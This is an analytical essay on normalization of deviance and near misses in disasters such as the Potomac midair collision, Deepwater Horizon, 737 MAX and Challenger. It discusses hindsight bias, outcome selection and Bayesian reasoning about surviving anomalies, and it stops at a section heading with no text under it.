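On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that crosses under the approach to runway 33. The National Transportation Safety Board said in March 2025 that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an airplane landing on that runway.

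The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) counts 15,214 earlier encounters near the airport, from October 2021 to December 2024, in which a commercial airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Michigan Public (2025) reported 944,179 commercial operations at the airport over the same period, or about one encounter for every 62 operations and one of the closest kind for every 11,000.

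Most of these encounters may not have been near misses. Under a practice called visual separation, a controller could let a helicopter pass close to an airplane if the helicopter pilot reported seeing the plane and agreed to avoid it. The count includes flights on which this worked as intended. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, and different data systems gave different totals. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports a separate count of about 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and between five and six within 500, and that 49 percent of the helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

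After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. One member remembered hearing that this was impossible because of "continuity of government operations or security", but the NTSB found no record of the proposal or a reply. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the area where the 2025 collision happened. The FAA's chart office declined because it used that term only for places on the ground.

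The FAA's national monitoring did not identify the airport as unusual because it combined all traffic and did not examine helicopters separately. Nobody routinely told helicopter operators when their aircraft had set off a collision warning in an airliner. According to Price, the Army's safety reporting system showed no near misses in the area.

The Army pilots interviewed by investigators generally believed that staying at or below 200 feet kept them clear of landing planes. One had flown Route 4 about 200 times and had met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. Each time, the tower had told him to wait until the plane landed. His experience was therefore evidence that waiting worked, but he also credited the altitude limit, and a conflict with a landing plane had "never even crossed his mind".

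On the night of the collision, the tower asked the jet to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and approved visual separation while the jet was still about 6.5 nautical miles from the helicopter. The NTSB found that the helicopter's instructor pilot had reported seeing the jet without positively identifying it. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the radio switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter's altitude limit. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be.

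### Blowouts before Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well, destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen wrote that dozens of Gulf wells had suffered minor blowouts during cementing in the previous two decades. These were harmless by chance, for example because the wind was favorable or nobody was welding near the leak. Companies took the lack of harm as a sign that their methods worked. Tinsley has since argued that near misses of this kind precede many, if not most, man-made disasters.

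Failure to pass on a warning also played a part in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Four months earlier, the crew of another rig owned by Transocean had declared a pressure test successful and then had to shut in a well in the North Sea when oil and gas surged up it. The presidential commission on the spill found that Transocean had prepared a presentation on the incident, but that it never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The crew therefore could not have come to accept the danger it described.

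### Normalization, concealment, ignorance and gambling

In Vaughan's account of Challenger, people noticed a departure from their own standard, reviewed it in good faith and officially accepted it. None of these accidents fully matches that sequence, although investigators examined all of them because they ended badly.

Operators at Texas City departed from a written standard in most startups. But they never submitted the overfilling for review, and their supervisors didn't know about it, so Dekker's idea of drift describes this better than Vaughan's account does. The history of the vent stack is closer to Vaughan's account because it involved official decisions. In 1992 the US workplace safety regulator cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar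 equipment, although its own rules called for a flare or equivalent in a major modification. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. These decisions kept a known hazard in place, but the Chemical Safety Board put more weight on cost-cutting than on any reassuring analysis.

One of Boeing's decisions about the 737 MAX resembles NASA's acceptance of eroded seals. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the planes. It concluded after a review that the fault did not affect safety, and left the correction for a software update planned for 2020. But Boeing told the FAA about this only after the Lion Air crash, and in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to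 stand trial. Concealment therefore explains part of what the FAA missed before the first crash, but much less about the months afterwards, when the agency had its own estimate of the danger. The FAA wanted the MCAS software changed, so it had not come to regard the danger as normal, but it gambled that no second crash would happen before the change.

The evidence on Titan points to both deliberate risk-taking and ignorance. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that people repeatedly warned Rush that the submersible was dangerous. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had deliberately exploited gaps in the regulations. It also found evidence of possible crimes and would have recommended a criminal referral had Rush survived. But according to *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025), the NTSB found that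 the company had tested the vessel inadequately and did not know it was damaged.

These findings are compatible, since Rush did not know about the damage partly because he had decided not to look. He also went on the dive himself, which suggests he believed the hull would hold. The case partly resembles normalization, because OceanGate had promised that its sensors would warn the pilot in time to turn back, yet according to The Jerusalem Post it never aborted a dive because of an alert. But Rush's explanation of the bang did not have to pass anything like NASA's readiness reviews before the next dive.

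The NTSB used Vaughan's language for the Washington collision, finding "a gradual normalization" of visual separation as the main way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart. This use is looser than hers, because the rules had long allowed the practice and the route had changed little since the first chart in 1986. Still, growing traffic and tightly scheduled arrivals had reduced the safety margin, which fits drift. The FAA's own standard required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of those reviews. But a former quality-control specialist at the tower told investigators that aircraft often came closer than the rules allowed, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". The tower's operations manager, in contrast, described its safety culture as "robust".

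### A review of 33 papers

Other researchers have applied Vaughan's term to many more industries. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four academic databases for that phrase and for "risk normalization", and found 147 papers after removing duplicates. They excluded papers that were not about safety in high-risk industries, papers they could not get in full, and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters. This left 33 papers, of which 14 were about healthcare.

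Sedlar and colleagues sorted passages from these papers into seven themes. The first was risk normalization, in which people become less sensitive to a danger they live with. Four themes concerned the organization: production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, and culture. The last two were a lack of negative consequences and the organization's response to warnings before an accident. They connected the themes in a loop in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, the risk seems smaller, and they take the shortcut again, until someone intervenes or an accident happens. A new safety device can speed up this process if workers treat it as permission to skip older precautions.

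Production pressure was a theme in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but risk normalization was a theme in only three. In energy and process industries, such as oil and chemicals, eight of the nine papers included risk normalization. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medicine's emphasis on individual blame may keep risk normalization hidden.

These counts reflect what researchers write about, not what causes accidents. The review classifies 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual, and 21 relied on secondary data, such as accident reports compiled by others. Seven of the remaining papers were case studies. A few researchers collected their own evidence. In one study based on 28 interviews in aviation, experienced pilots described getting used to the risks of flying in bad weather. For the review, one person coded all the passages, and the team did not grade the quality of the papers. "Risk normalization"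 was one of the search terms, which partly explains its prominence among the themes.

The review also defines normalization of deviance as something that happens to people who repeatedly break standard procedures without bad consequences. The Texas City operators clearly fit that definition, but the Challenger engineers may not, because they followed their procedures. Sedlar and colleagues regard their loop as untested. They propose experiments in which workers judge invented scenarios, so that researchers can change one factor at a time and see whether people become more willing to repeat a shortcut after it causes no harm.

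## Hindsight and the charge that the explanation cannot fail

Most of the evidence for normalization of deviance comes from investigations of disasters. Investigators know that something went wrong, search the organization's past for departures from its rules or designs, and find them. Critics object that investigators would find such departures in any complex organization. Dekker writes that organizations have "messy interiors" whether or not an accident is coming. In the shuttle's later years, for example, NASA had waivers in force for more than 3,000 of the roughly 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. If one of those parts had failed at random, investigators would have had about a three in four chance of finding a signed waiver for it.

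Hindsight bias makes the danger look more obvious than it was, and inquiries rarely examine organizations that had no accident. The strongest form of the objection is that no evidence could count against the explanation if its proponents can also dismiss every safe year as luck.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what led to it. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different possible ending as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been,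 given the facts in the passage.

English-speaking students who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2 percent on average, compared with 33.8 percent among those who did not know the ending. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who did not know. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events, and in every one the people who had read an ending thought it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

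The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after serious defeats. In the Hebrew version, students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who did not know the ending. Investigators make a similar judgment when they choose a few memos out of thousands for a report.

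Some of the increase could be sensible learning, since a Gurkha victory is evidence that the Gurkhas were strong. So in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of uninformed students. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points. An inquiry member who sincerely tries to work out what the engineers could have seen may therefore overestimate it.

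Only 2.1 percent of the informed students in the first experiment called the reported ending certain, so these experiments do not show that people with hindsight see every disaster as inevitable. Reporting an ending raised its estimated probability proportionally more when the ending was unlikely, which is worrying because accidents are rare. But even the least likely ending in the study had an average estimate of about 6 percent.

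Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a 2021 study with 890 participants that repeated the second experiment and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the bias is better established than its size in Fischhoff's design.

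### Nine accidents out of ten

Suppose that 1,000 organizations do similar dangerous work, and that 900 of them tolerate departures from their own standards while 100 are strict. Nine of the tolerant organizations and one of the strict ones have a serious accident. Someone who investigated all ten accidents could correctly report that deviance preceded 90 percent of them. Yet the accident rate is 1 percent in both groups, so tolerance made no difference to the risk.

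Whether the 90 percent figure is informative depends on how common tolerance is among all organizations, which accident inquiries do not measure. The table uses the same ten accidents throughout and varies only how common tolerance is.

| Tolerant organizations out of 1,000 | Accident rate among the tolerant | Accident rate among the strict |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 1% | 1% |
| 950 | 0.9% | 2% |

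If 500 organizations are tolerant, their accident risk is nine times that of the others, but if 950 are, it is about half. This ratio is the odds of tolerance among organizations that had accidents, here 9 to 1, divided by the odds among all organizations. In the original example both odds are 9 to 1, so the ratio is one.

Social scientists call the mistake selecting on the outcome. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) argues that just as many departures from procedure may come before safe outcomes, so finding that violations precede accidents would be a tautology. He cites earlier work but gives no counts, so the claim is plausible but unproven. NASA's managers made the same mistake before the Challenger launch when they compared only the flights with damaged seals. The Texas City records include startups that ended safely, but only one of the 19 stayed within limits,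 which is too few for a comparison.

This argument counts against the general claim that tolerating anomalies makes accidents more likely, but it is much weaker against a physical explanation of a single accident. The joint that NASA had accepted was the part that failed on Challenger, and establishing that does not require comparing many space agencies.

### An explanation that fits every outcome

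If an organization tolerates an anomaly and then has an accident, a believer in the theory can say that normalization caused it, and if no accident follows, that one has not happened yet. Changes in the number of anomaly reports can also be made to fit the theory. Sedlar and colleagues describe researchers who found that shuttle anomaly reports fell before each disaster and attributed the fall to normalization rather than repair. But Vaughan had treated the growing frequency of O-ring damage as part of normalization, so a rise in reports could have supported the theory too.

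Other safety theories have the same problem. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that a major accident can seem to prove a theory wrong until someone explains in hindsight how it fits. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. "There is no way to avoid this possible circularity," he wrote in a footnote quoted in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). He suggested testing his scheme on systems he had not used to build it.

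Dekker concedes that drift is hard to predict. In *Why we need new accident models*, he blames the difficulty on models that treat organizations like machines with broken parts. A critic could just as well conclude that drift is a pattern people recognize only after a failure.

### When departing from the rules keeps work safe

Even a reliable count of rule violations would not necessarily measure danger. Dekker's main example is aircraft maintenance. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, but mechanics use it to mean that they finished the job, perhaps without the right tool and with half an hour before the next flight. Among themselves, they regard such improvisation as skill. Workers in a labor dispute can bring an operation to a halt by following every rule, which suggests that the operation normally depends on their breaking some.

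Following procedure can also be dangerous. In 1998 the crew of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, smelled burning and then saw smoke. The copilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early, but the captain wanted to work through the checklists first. The fire made the plane uncontrollable before they could land, and all 229 people aboard died. Dekker uses the crash to describe a double bind: people get blamed for inflexibility if they follow a rule and fail, and for disobedience if they adapt and fail. But he too starts with a disaster and looks back. The crew did not know how serious the fire was or whether a quicker descent would have saved them.

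The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has developed a similar idea into an approach called Safety-II, which involves studying everyday work to find out how people adapt to gaps in their plans (Provan, 2020). He contrasts it with Safety-I, his name for concentrating on what goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped write reports on Columbia and Texas City, rejects the contrast. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a "strawman" that she does not recognize from 40 years in the field, and Safety-II "a giant step backward". The dispute is partly about what safety engineers do, and her evidence on that point is her own experience.

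The defense of useful rule-breaking weakens the popular version of normalization, in which workers get used to shortcuts, more than it weakens Vaughan's original account, in which the engineers followed the rules. Dekker himself accepts that normalization happens, and says one ingredient is treating past success as a guarantee of future safety. But he does not provide a way to tell a skilled adaptation from a dangerous one in advance. Someone who decides whether a shortcut was expertise or deviance by whether the plane crashed is showing outcome bias.

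### High-reliability organizations and Sagan

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which did dangerous work and had long records of safety. Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group's examples included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management. Weick and his colleagues later attributed the safety records to habits such as a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to accept simple explanations, and a willingness to let the most expert person decide. If they are right, an organization can go on for decades treating small anomalies as warnings.

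The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this view in the 1990s with a history of near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's pessimism fitted the record better. But as Leveson and colleagues point out, readers can conclude from the same incidents either that the world was repeatedly lucky or that the safeguards worked, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident.

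The two sides also disagree about backups. The 2019 overview *High reliability organizations* lists redundancy among the recommended features, because one channel can take over if another fails. Perrow and Sagan argued that redundancy makes a system more complicated and may lead people to take more risks because they trust the backup. Challenger's second O-ring is an example of misplaced trust in a backup.

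The Berkeley researchers also had a selection problem, because they chose organizations with good records and asked what those organizations had in common. Organizations with bad records may have had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues think the chosen organizations were safe largely because their designers had given them a wide safety margin. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier could delay or divert its planes in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited.

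Comparing hospitals avoids choosing only the successes. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed members of a network of children's hospitals and compared their practices with the harm their patients suffered. A higher safety culture score was associated with less serious harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95). The overall high-reliability score had no clear association with harm (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.78 to 1.05). Only 25 of the 95 invited sites were in the final analysis, and the researchers tested several scores, so the one positive result could be chance and the study gives the theory weak support at best.

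### Replies to the objection

Vaughan's main defense is that she reconstructed what people knew at the time. She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and the engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch, which she obtained through a freedom-of-information request. She used these sources to build a chronology of decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, including those for the many launches that ended safely. She also abandoned her hypothesis of misconduct, which shows that she was willing to be wrong, but not that she tested normalization as severely.

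Documents written before an accident do not change when readers learn the outcome, but the archive exists because of the accident. Investigators collected papers about the boosters, and Vaughan had no equivalent collection for the other parts that flew under waivers. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that hindsight could also affect which pages a researcher finds important. Dekker (2002) describes a method for investigators to work out how people's actions made sense to them at the time. This may make an inquiry fairer, but it cannot provide the missing comparison with organizations that had no accident.

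Another reply is that some people wrote their warnings down beforehand. Boisjoly described the failure of a field joint six months before Challenger, and the FAA estimated the danger of further 737 MAX crashes three months before the second one. Hindsight cannot have invented these warnings, although it may explain why people remember them and forget others. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff says that a book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his first experiments. The book described how people later blamed the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. Boisjoly's warning is stronger evidence than most because he named the part and the way it would fail. To know how much weight such warnings deserve in general, researchers would have to count the equally specific ones that no accident followed.

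The best answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is that normalization is a process, so researchers can look for it before an accident happens. If it is happening, an organization's written criteria should loosen after uneventful operations, without new evidence that the looser limits are safe. This prediction fails if the criteria stay the same, tighten, or loosen only after adequate tests.

NASA's history with foam fits the prediction well, because managers downgraded foam loss to a repair issue without understanding its cause. The O-rings fit it less well, because Thiokol's calculation and laboratory test count as new evidence about rings that had sealed, but not about rings that sealed late. A researcher would have to define relevant evidence before reading the records, because otherwise almost any decision could be counted for or against the prediction.

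### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers would score each organization's deviations before learning whether it later had an accident. They could read its waivers, reviews, and successive versions of its safety criteria, and record each change to a limit and the evidence supporting it. For past cases, someone else could first remove every reference to the outcome from these records.

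The sample would also need comparison organizations that do similar work with similar hazards, chosen without regard to their safety records. Sedlar and colleagues suggest testing their model with case studies, among other methods, but case studies that begin with accidents would repeat the original problem.

Such a test would need a large sample because accidents are rare. Suppose that strict organizations have a 1 percent chance of an accident during the study and tolerant ones have a 2 percent chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 organizations in each group. They could count more common events instead, such as leaks or minor injuries, but Texas City's low injury rate was a poor guide to its risk of an explosion.

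Finally, the researchers would have to say in advance what result would count against the theory. One accident at a strict organization would not be enough, because accidents can have other causes. But if a study large enough to detect a difference found no more accidents at organizations that loosened their criteria without evidence than at the others, it would seriously weaken the claim that normalization makes disasters more likely. And if organizations tightened their criteria after harmless anomalies as often as they loosened them, normalization would not be the usual response to such anomalies.

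## What surviving an anomaly implies about the risk

An organization deciding whether to operate again usually has only its own track record to go on, which may include anomalies that did no harm. Probability theory shows how much that record should change its estimate of the risk. This gives a standard for judging what NASA's managers concluded from their own record.

### A record with no failures

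Suppose every operation has the same independent chance, p, of ending in disaster. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

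For the 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger, 3/n gives an upper limit of 12.5 percent on the failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 11.7 percent. The flights therefore ruled out only failure rates above roughly 12 percent, or one loss in every eight or nine flights.

| Failure rate per flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
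| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 8.5 | 5% |

Feynman found that NASA's management estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. A run of 24 successful flights was almost certain if the managers were right, but also likely if the engineers were right, so the record barely helped to choose between the two estimates. NASA would have needed 300,000 successful flights, or one a day for more than 800 years, to bring the 3/n bound on the risk down to 1 in 100,000.

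To get a best estimate of the risk, rather than an upper bound, people have to combine the record with what they believed beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that the choice of prior is especially important when there have been no failures. They discuss three common priors meant to represent ignorance. After 24 successful flights, these give a chance of failure on the next flight of 3.8 percent, 2 percent and zero.

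They recommend using whatever relevant knowledge is available, and NASA had some. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, so 1 in 50 was a reasonable starting estimate for a flight. Treating that estimate as one loss in 50 earlier flights and adding the shuttle's 24 successes gives a risk of 1 in 74. The clean record would therefore have justified lowering the starting estimate by about a third, but the managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than that estimate.

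Using the upper bound as an estimate can also make a warning look less serious than it is. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3 percent using the statisticians' best estimate of that rate. Winkler and colleagues point out that choosing a cautious figure for the test's error rate led to a less cautious conclusion about the child.

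### A near miss under Bayes' rule

In a near miss, both the anomaly and the absence of a disaster are evidence about the risk. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can account for both. Suppose a system is equally likely to be robust or fragile. A robust system shows a certain anomaly in 10 percent of operations and survives it 99 percent of the time. A fragile one shows it in 50 percent of operations and survives it 80 percent of the time.

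In 1,000 operations, a robust system would have 100 anomalies and survive 99 of them, while a fragile one would have 500 and survive 400. The fragile system therefore accounts for 400 of the 499 survived anomalies. If the system was equally likely to be robust or fragile at first, surviving an anomaly should raise the probability that it is fragile from 50 to about 80 percent. The chance of disaster on the next operation rises from about 5 to 8 percent, even though no disaster has occurred.

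The result changes if people had already taken the anomaly's frequency into account when they settled on even odds. Their only new information is then that the system survived. A robust system survives 990 of every 1,000 anomalies and a fragile one survives 800, so the probability that the system is fragile falls to about 45 percent.

The vulnerable reading is correct when the observer has just learned that the anomaly can happen, and the resilient reading is correct when the observer already expected the anomaly and has learned only that the system survived it. When engineers found erosion after the shuttle's second flight, the erosion was news. By 1985 they expected some erosion, so another safe landing gave them a little more reason for confidence. But some of the damage was new even then, such as the gas leaks on the cold flight that January.

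People go wrong if they treat the anomaly as old news without ever having counted it as bad news. Suppose four more of the same anomalies follow, that everyone expects them whether the system is robust or fragile, and that the system survives them all. Someone who counted the first anomaly properly would now put the probability of a fragile system at 63 percent. Someone who counted only the five survivals would put it at 26 percent. Each of the second person's adjustments is correct, and the mistake is the one they left out at the start. (How people actually judge near misses is a separate question, although Dillon and Tinsley found that such events made people feel safer without necessarily changing their calculated probability of failure.)

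If engineers can explain an anomaly by showing that a robust system would produce it just as often as a fragile one, the anomaly is no longer a reason to suspect fragility. NASA's leak checks partly explained the O-ring erosion, but not why some rings sealed late or never sealed.

Operations without the anomaly are also evidence. In the example, three clean operations after the near miss would lower the probability of a fragile system from 80 to 41 percent. So people were right to take comfort from clean flights after a damaged seal, as long as the flights were similar. But most of the later flights before Challenger had damage, and because the design was supposed to have none, this was strong evidence against it.

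### When survival is good evidence

Survival is most informative when a fragile system would probably have failed. In the example, even the fragile system survives the anomaly 80 percent of the time, so one survival is weak evidence. If it survived only one anomaly in five, one survival would barely change the odds.

Both 3/n and the example also assume that the next operation will resemble past ones and that surviving an operation does not weaken the system. Challenger's launch, colder than any before it, violated the first assumption. Each dive could have weakened Titan's hull, which would violate the second. After a large design change, the old record applies only in part.

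Surviving an anomaly is more informative when the margin is measured, because people can see how close the system came to failing and whether it is getting closer. To judge this, they need to know where the failure point is and how much the damage varies from one operation to the next. Minor damage is less reassuring if nobody can explain why there wasn't more.

It also matters whether a barrier worked as designed, like the pharmacist's final check, or luck prevented the disaster, like the driver's empty road. The shuttle's secondary O-ring was a real barrier, but its record was short. After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit counted seven joints in which the primary ring had both eroded and let gas past, reporting the figure in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. The secondary ring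 held every time, but seven successes rule out only failure rates above about 35 percent. The committee noted that NASA had "nothing like" 1,000 successes without a failure. Five of the seven were also nozzle joints, not the kind that failed on Challenger.

### Feynman's objections in detail

In Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, the player learns nothing about the risk by surviving. Someone who spins the cylinder before every shot knows that the risk is one in six, and a harmless shot does not change that. NASA did not know its risk, so every safe flight was some evidence of safety. Suppose a player thinks the gun is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet in six chambers. One harmless shot lowers the probability that it is loaded from 50 to about 45 percent. That small drop is consistent with Feynman's phrase "little comfort".

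He also explained why the claimed "safety factor of three" did not measure a margin. The officials were confident partly because they had a formula for predicting erosion, but its constants came from fitting a curve to test data rather than from understanding the process. Some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. The audit committee cited experiments in which a ring failed to seal once it had eroded by 0.15 inch. Thiokol had calculated a maximum of 0.090 inch, and twice that, 0.18 inch, would have been past the point of failure.

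Feynman found the same weakening of standards for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seemed to have started with the Federal Aviation Administration's practice of certifying an engine for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. The FAA counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. But when blades in the shuttle's fuel pump cracked, NASA limited their use to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, because that was the earliest anyone had found a crack.

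This gave up the factor of two. Inspectors had noticed the crack at 1,375 seconds, but it could have formed at any time after 1,100 seconds, when they had last seen the blades without cracks. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Defenders of the limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, but two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

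Some people at NASA argued that a cracked blade was not a failure, because inspectors could replace it before it broke. This turned the cracks into a maintenance problem, much as managers did with foam damage. Feynman accepted that the argument might be right, since three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades and none had broken, but he asked how anyone could be sure that cracks always grew slowly enough. The FAA was considering allowing credit for the time between cracking and breaking, but only if engineers used known models, thoroughly tested the materials and stayed within a known range of experience. Feynman wrote that the shuttle engine met none of these conditions.

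Feynman thought past operation had some use as evidence. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had studied the failures and probably fixed many of the faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that meant a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Managers claimed 1 in 100,000. He argued that unless the true risk was tiny, failures and near failures would show up early enough for people to estimate it before a disaster.

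Richard Feynman used the shuttle's flight software as an example of how to check for safety properly. An independent group tested each new version as if it were a customer trying to find mistakes. The testers found errors only about six times, and treated each as very serious even though it had harmed nobody. Passing these tests was much better evidence of safety than a flight on which a hidden error happened not to matter, because the testers were trying to make the program fail.

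### What all the flights showed about cold

Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching handout from the University of Waterloo, reprints the introduction to a reanalysis of the O-ring data by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). The night before the launch, Thiokol and NASA compared only the seven flights with damaged field joints. Plotted against temperature, these flights form a rough U, with damage at both ends of the temperature range, so cold does not appear to be the cause. The shape depended heavily on one flight at 75°F with two damaged rings.

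The undamaged flights show how often warm joints came through unharmed, but the engineers left them out because they thought those flights could not reveal an effect of temperature. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered, seven had damage, including all four of the coldest. If temperature had made no difference, all four would have been among the seven only about once in 250 times. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because anyone choosing where "cold" begins has already seen the data.

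Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the flights with and without damage to estimate how the chance of damage changed with temperature. They then estimated the chance that damage would lead to a catastrophic failure of a field joint. They put the overall chance of such a failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, and at 2 percent or more if the launch had waited until the joints reached 60°F.

The audit committee published a similar calculation, which shows how the steps fit together. It modeled the chance of erosion with a logistic regression, a method that keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. With the leak-check pressure used on recent flights, its equation was:

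ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

Here p is the chance that a field joint's primary ring erodes and t is the joint's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The equation gives a chance of 1 percent at 75°F, 13 percent at 60°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F.

The committee then multiplied 0.95 by the chance that gas would leak past an eroded ring, which had happened in 7 of 24 cases, and by the chance that the secondary ring would then erode, which had happened in 2 of 7. This gave about 8 percent per joint. The last factor was the chance that an eroded secondary ring would fail, and nobody had data on that because none had failed before Challenger. If that chance was one in four, the 90 percent interval for the probability of losing at least one of the six field joints ran from about 1 to 12 percent.

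Gas had leaked past 29 percent of eroded field-joint rings, compared with only 1.5 percent of rings without erosion. This supports Feynman's view that erosion was a warning, because the leaks were more dangerous than the erosion and often came with it. But the 29 percent is only two cases out of seven, and the same cause could have produced both faults.

Neither estimate is precise. The earlier flights took place between 53 and 81°F, and Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". Both analyses use the same flights, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The evidence that cold made damage more likely is stronger than the evidence for any particular chance of disaster.

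The reanalysis also used information that Thiokol's engineers lacked. *Representation and Misrepresentation* criticizes Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, for claiming that a simple graph of damage against temperature would have saved the astronauts. It points out that the engineers had tried and failed to get the temperatures for all the flights, and that their main worry was gas leaking past the rings, which Tufte's graph did not track. It is therefore unfair to blame the engineers for not producing the later analysis, but the managers could still have recognized that a plot without the undamaged flights was no evidence that cold was harmless. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley add that the question of whether the launch was unsafe could only be answered with a probability, so the engineers could never have met a demand for proof.

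### Disasters that leave no observers

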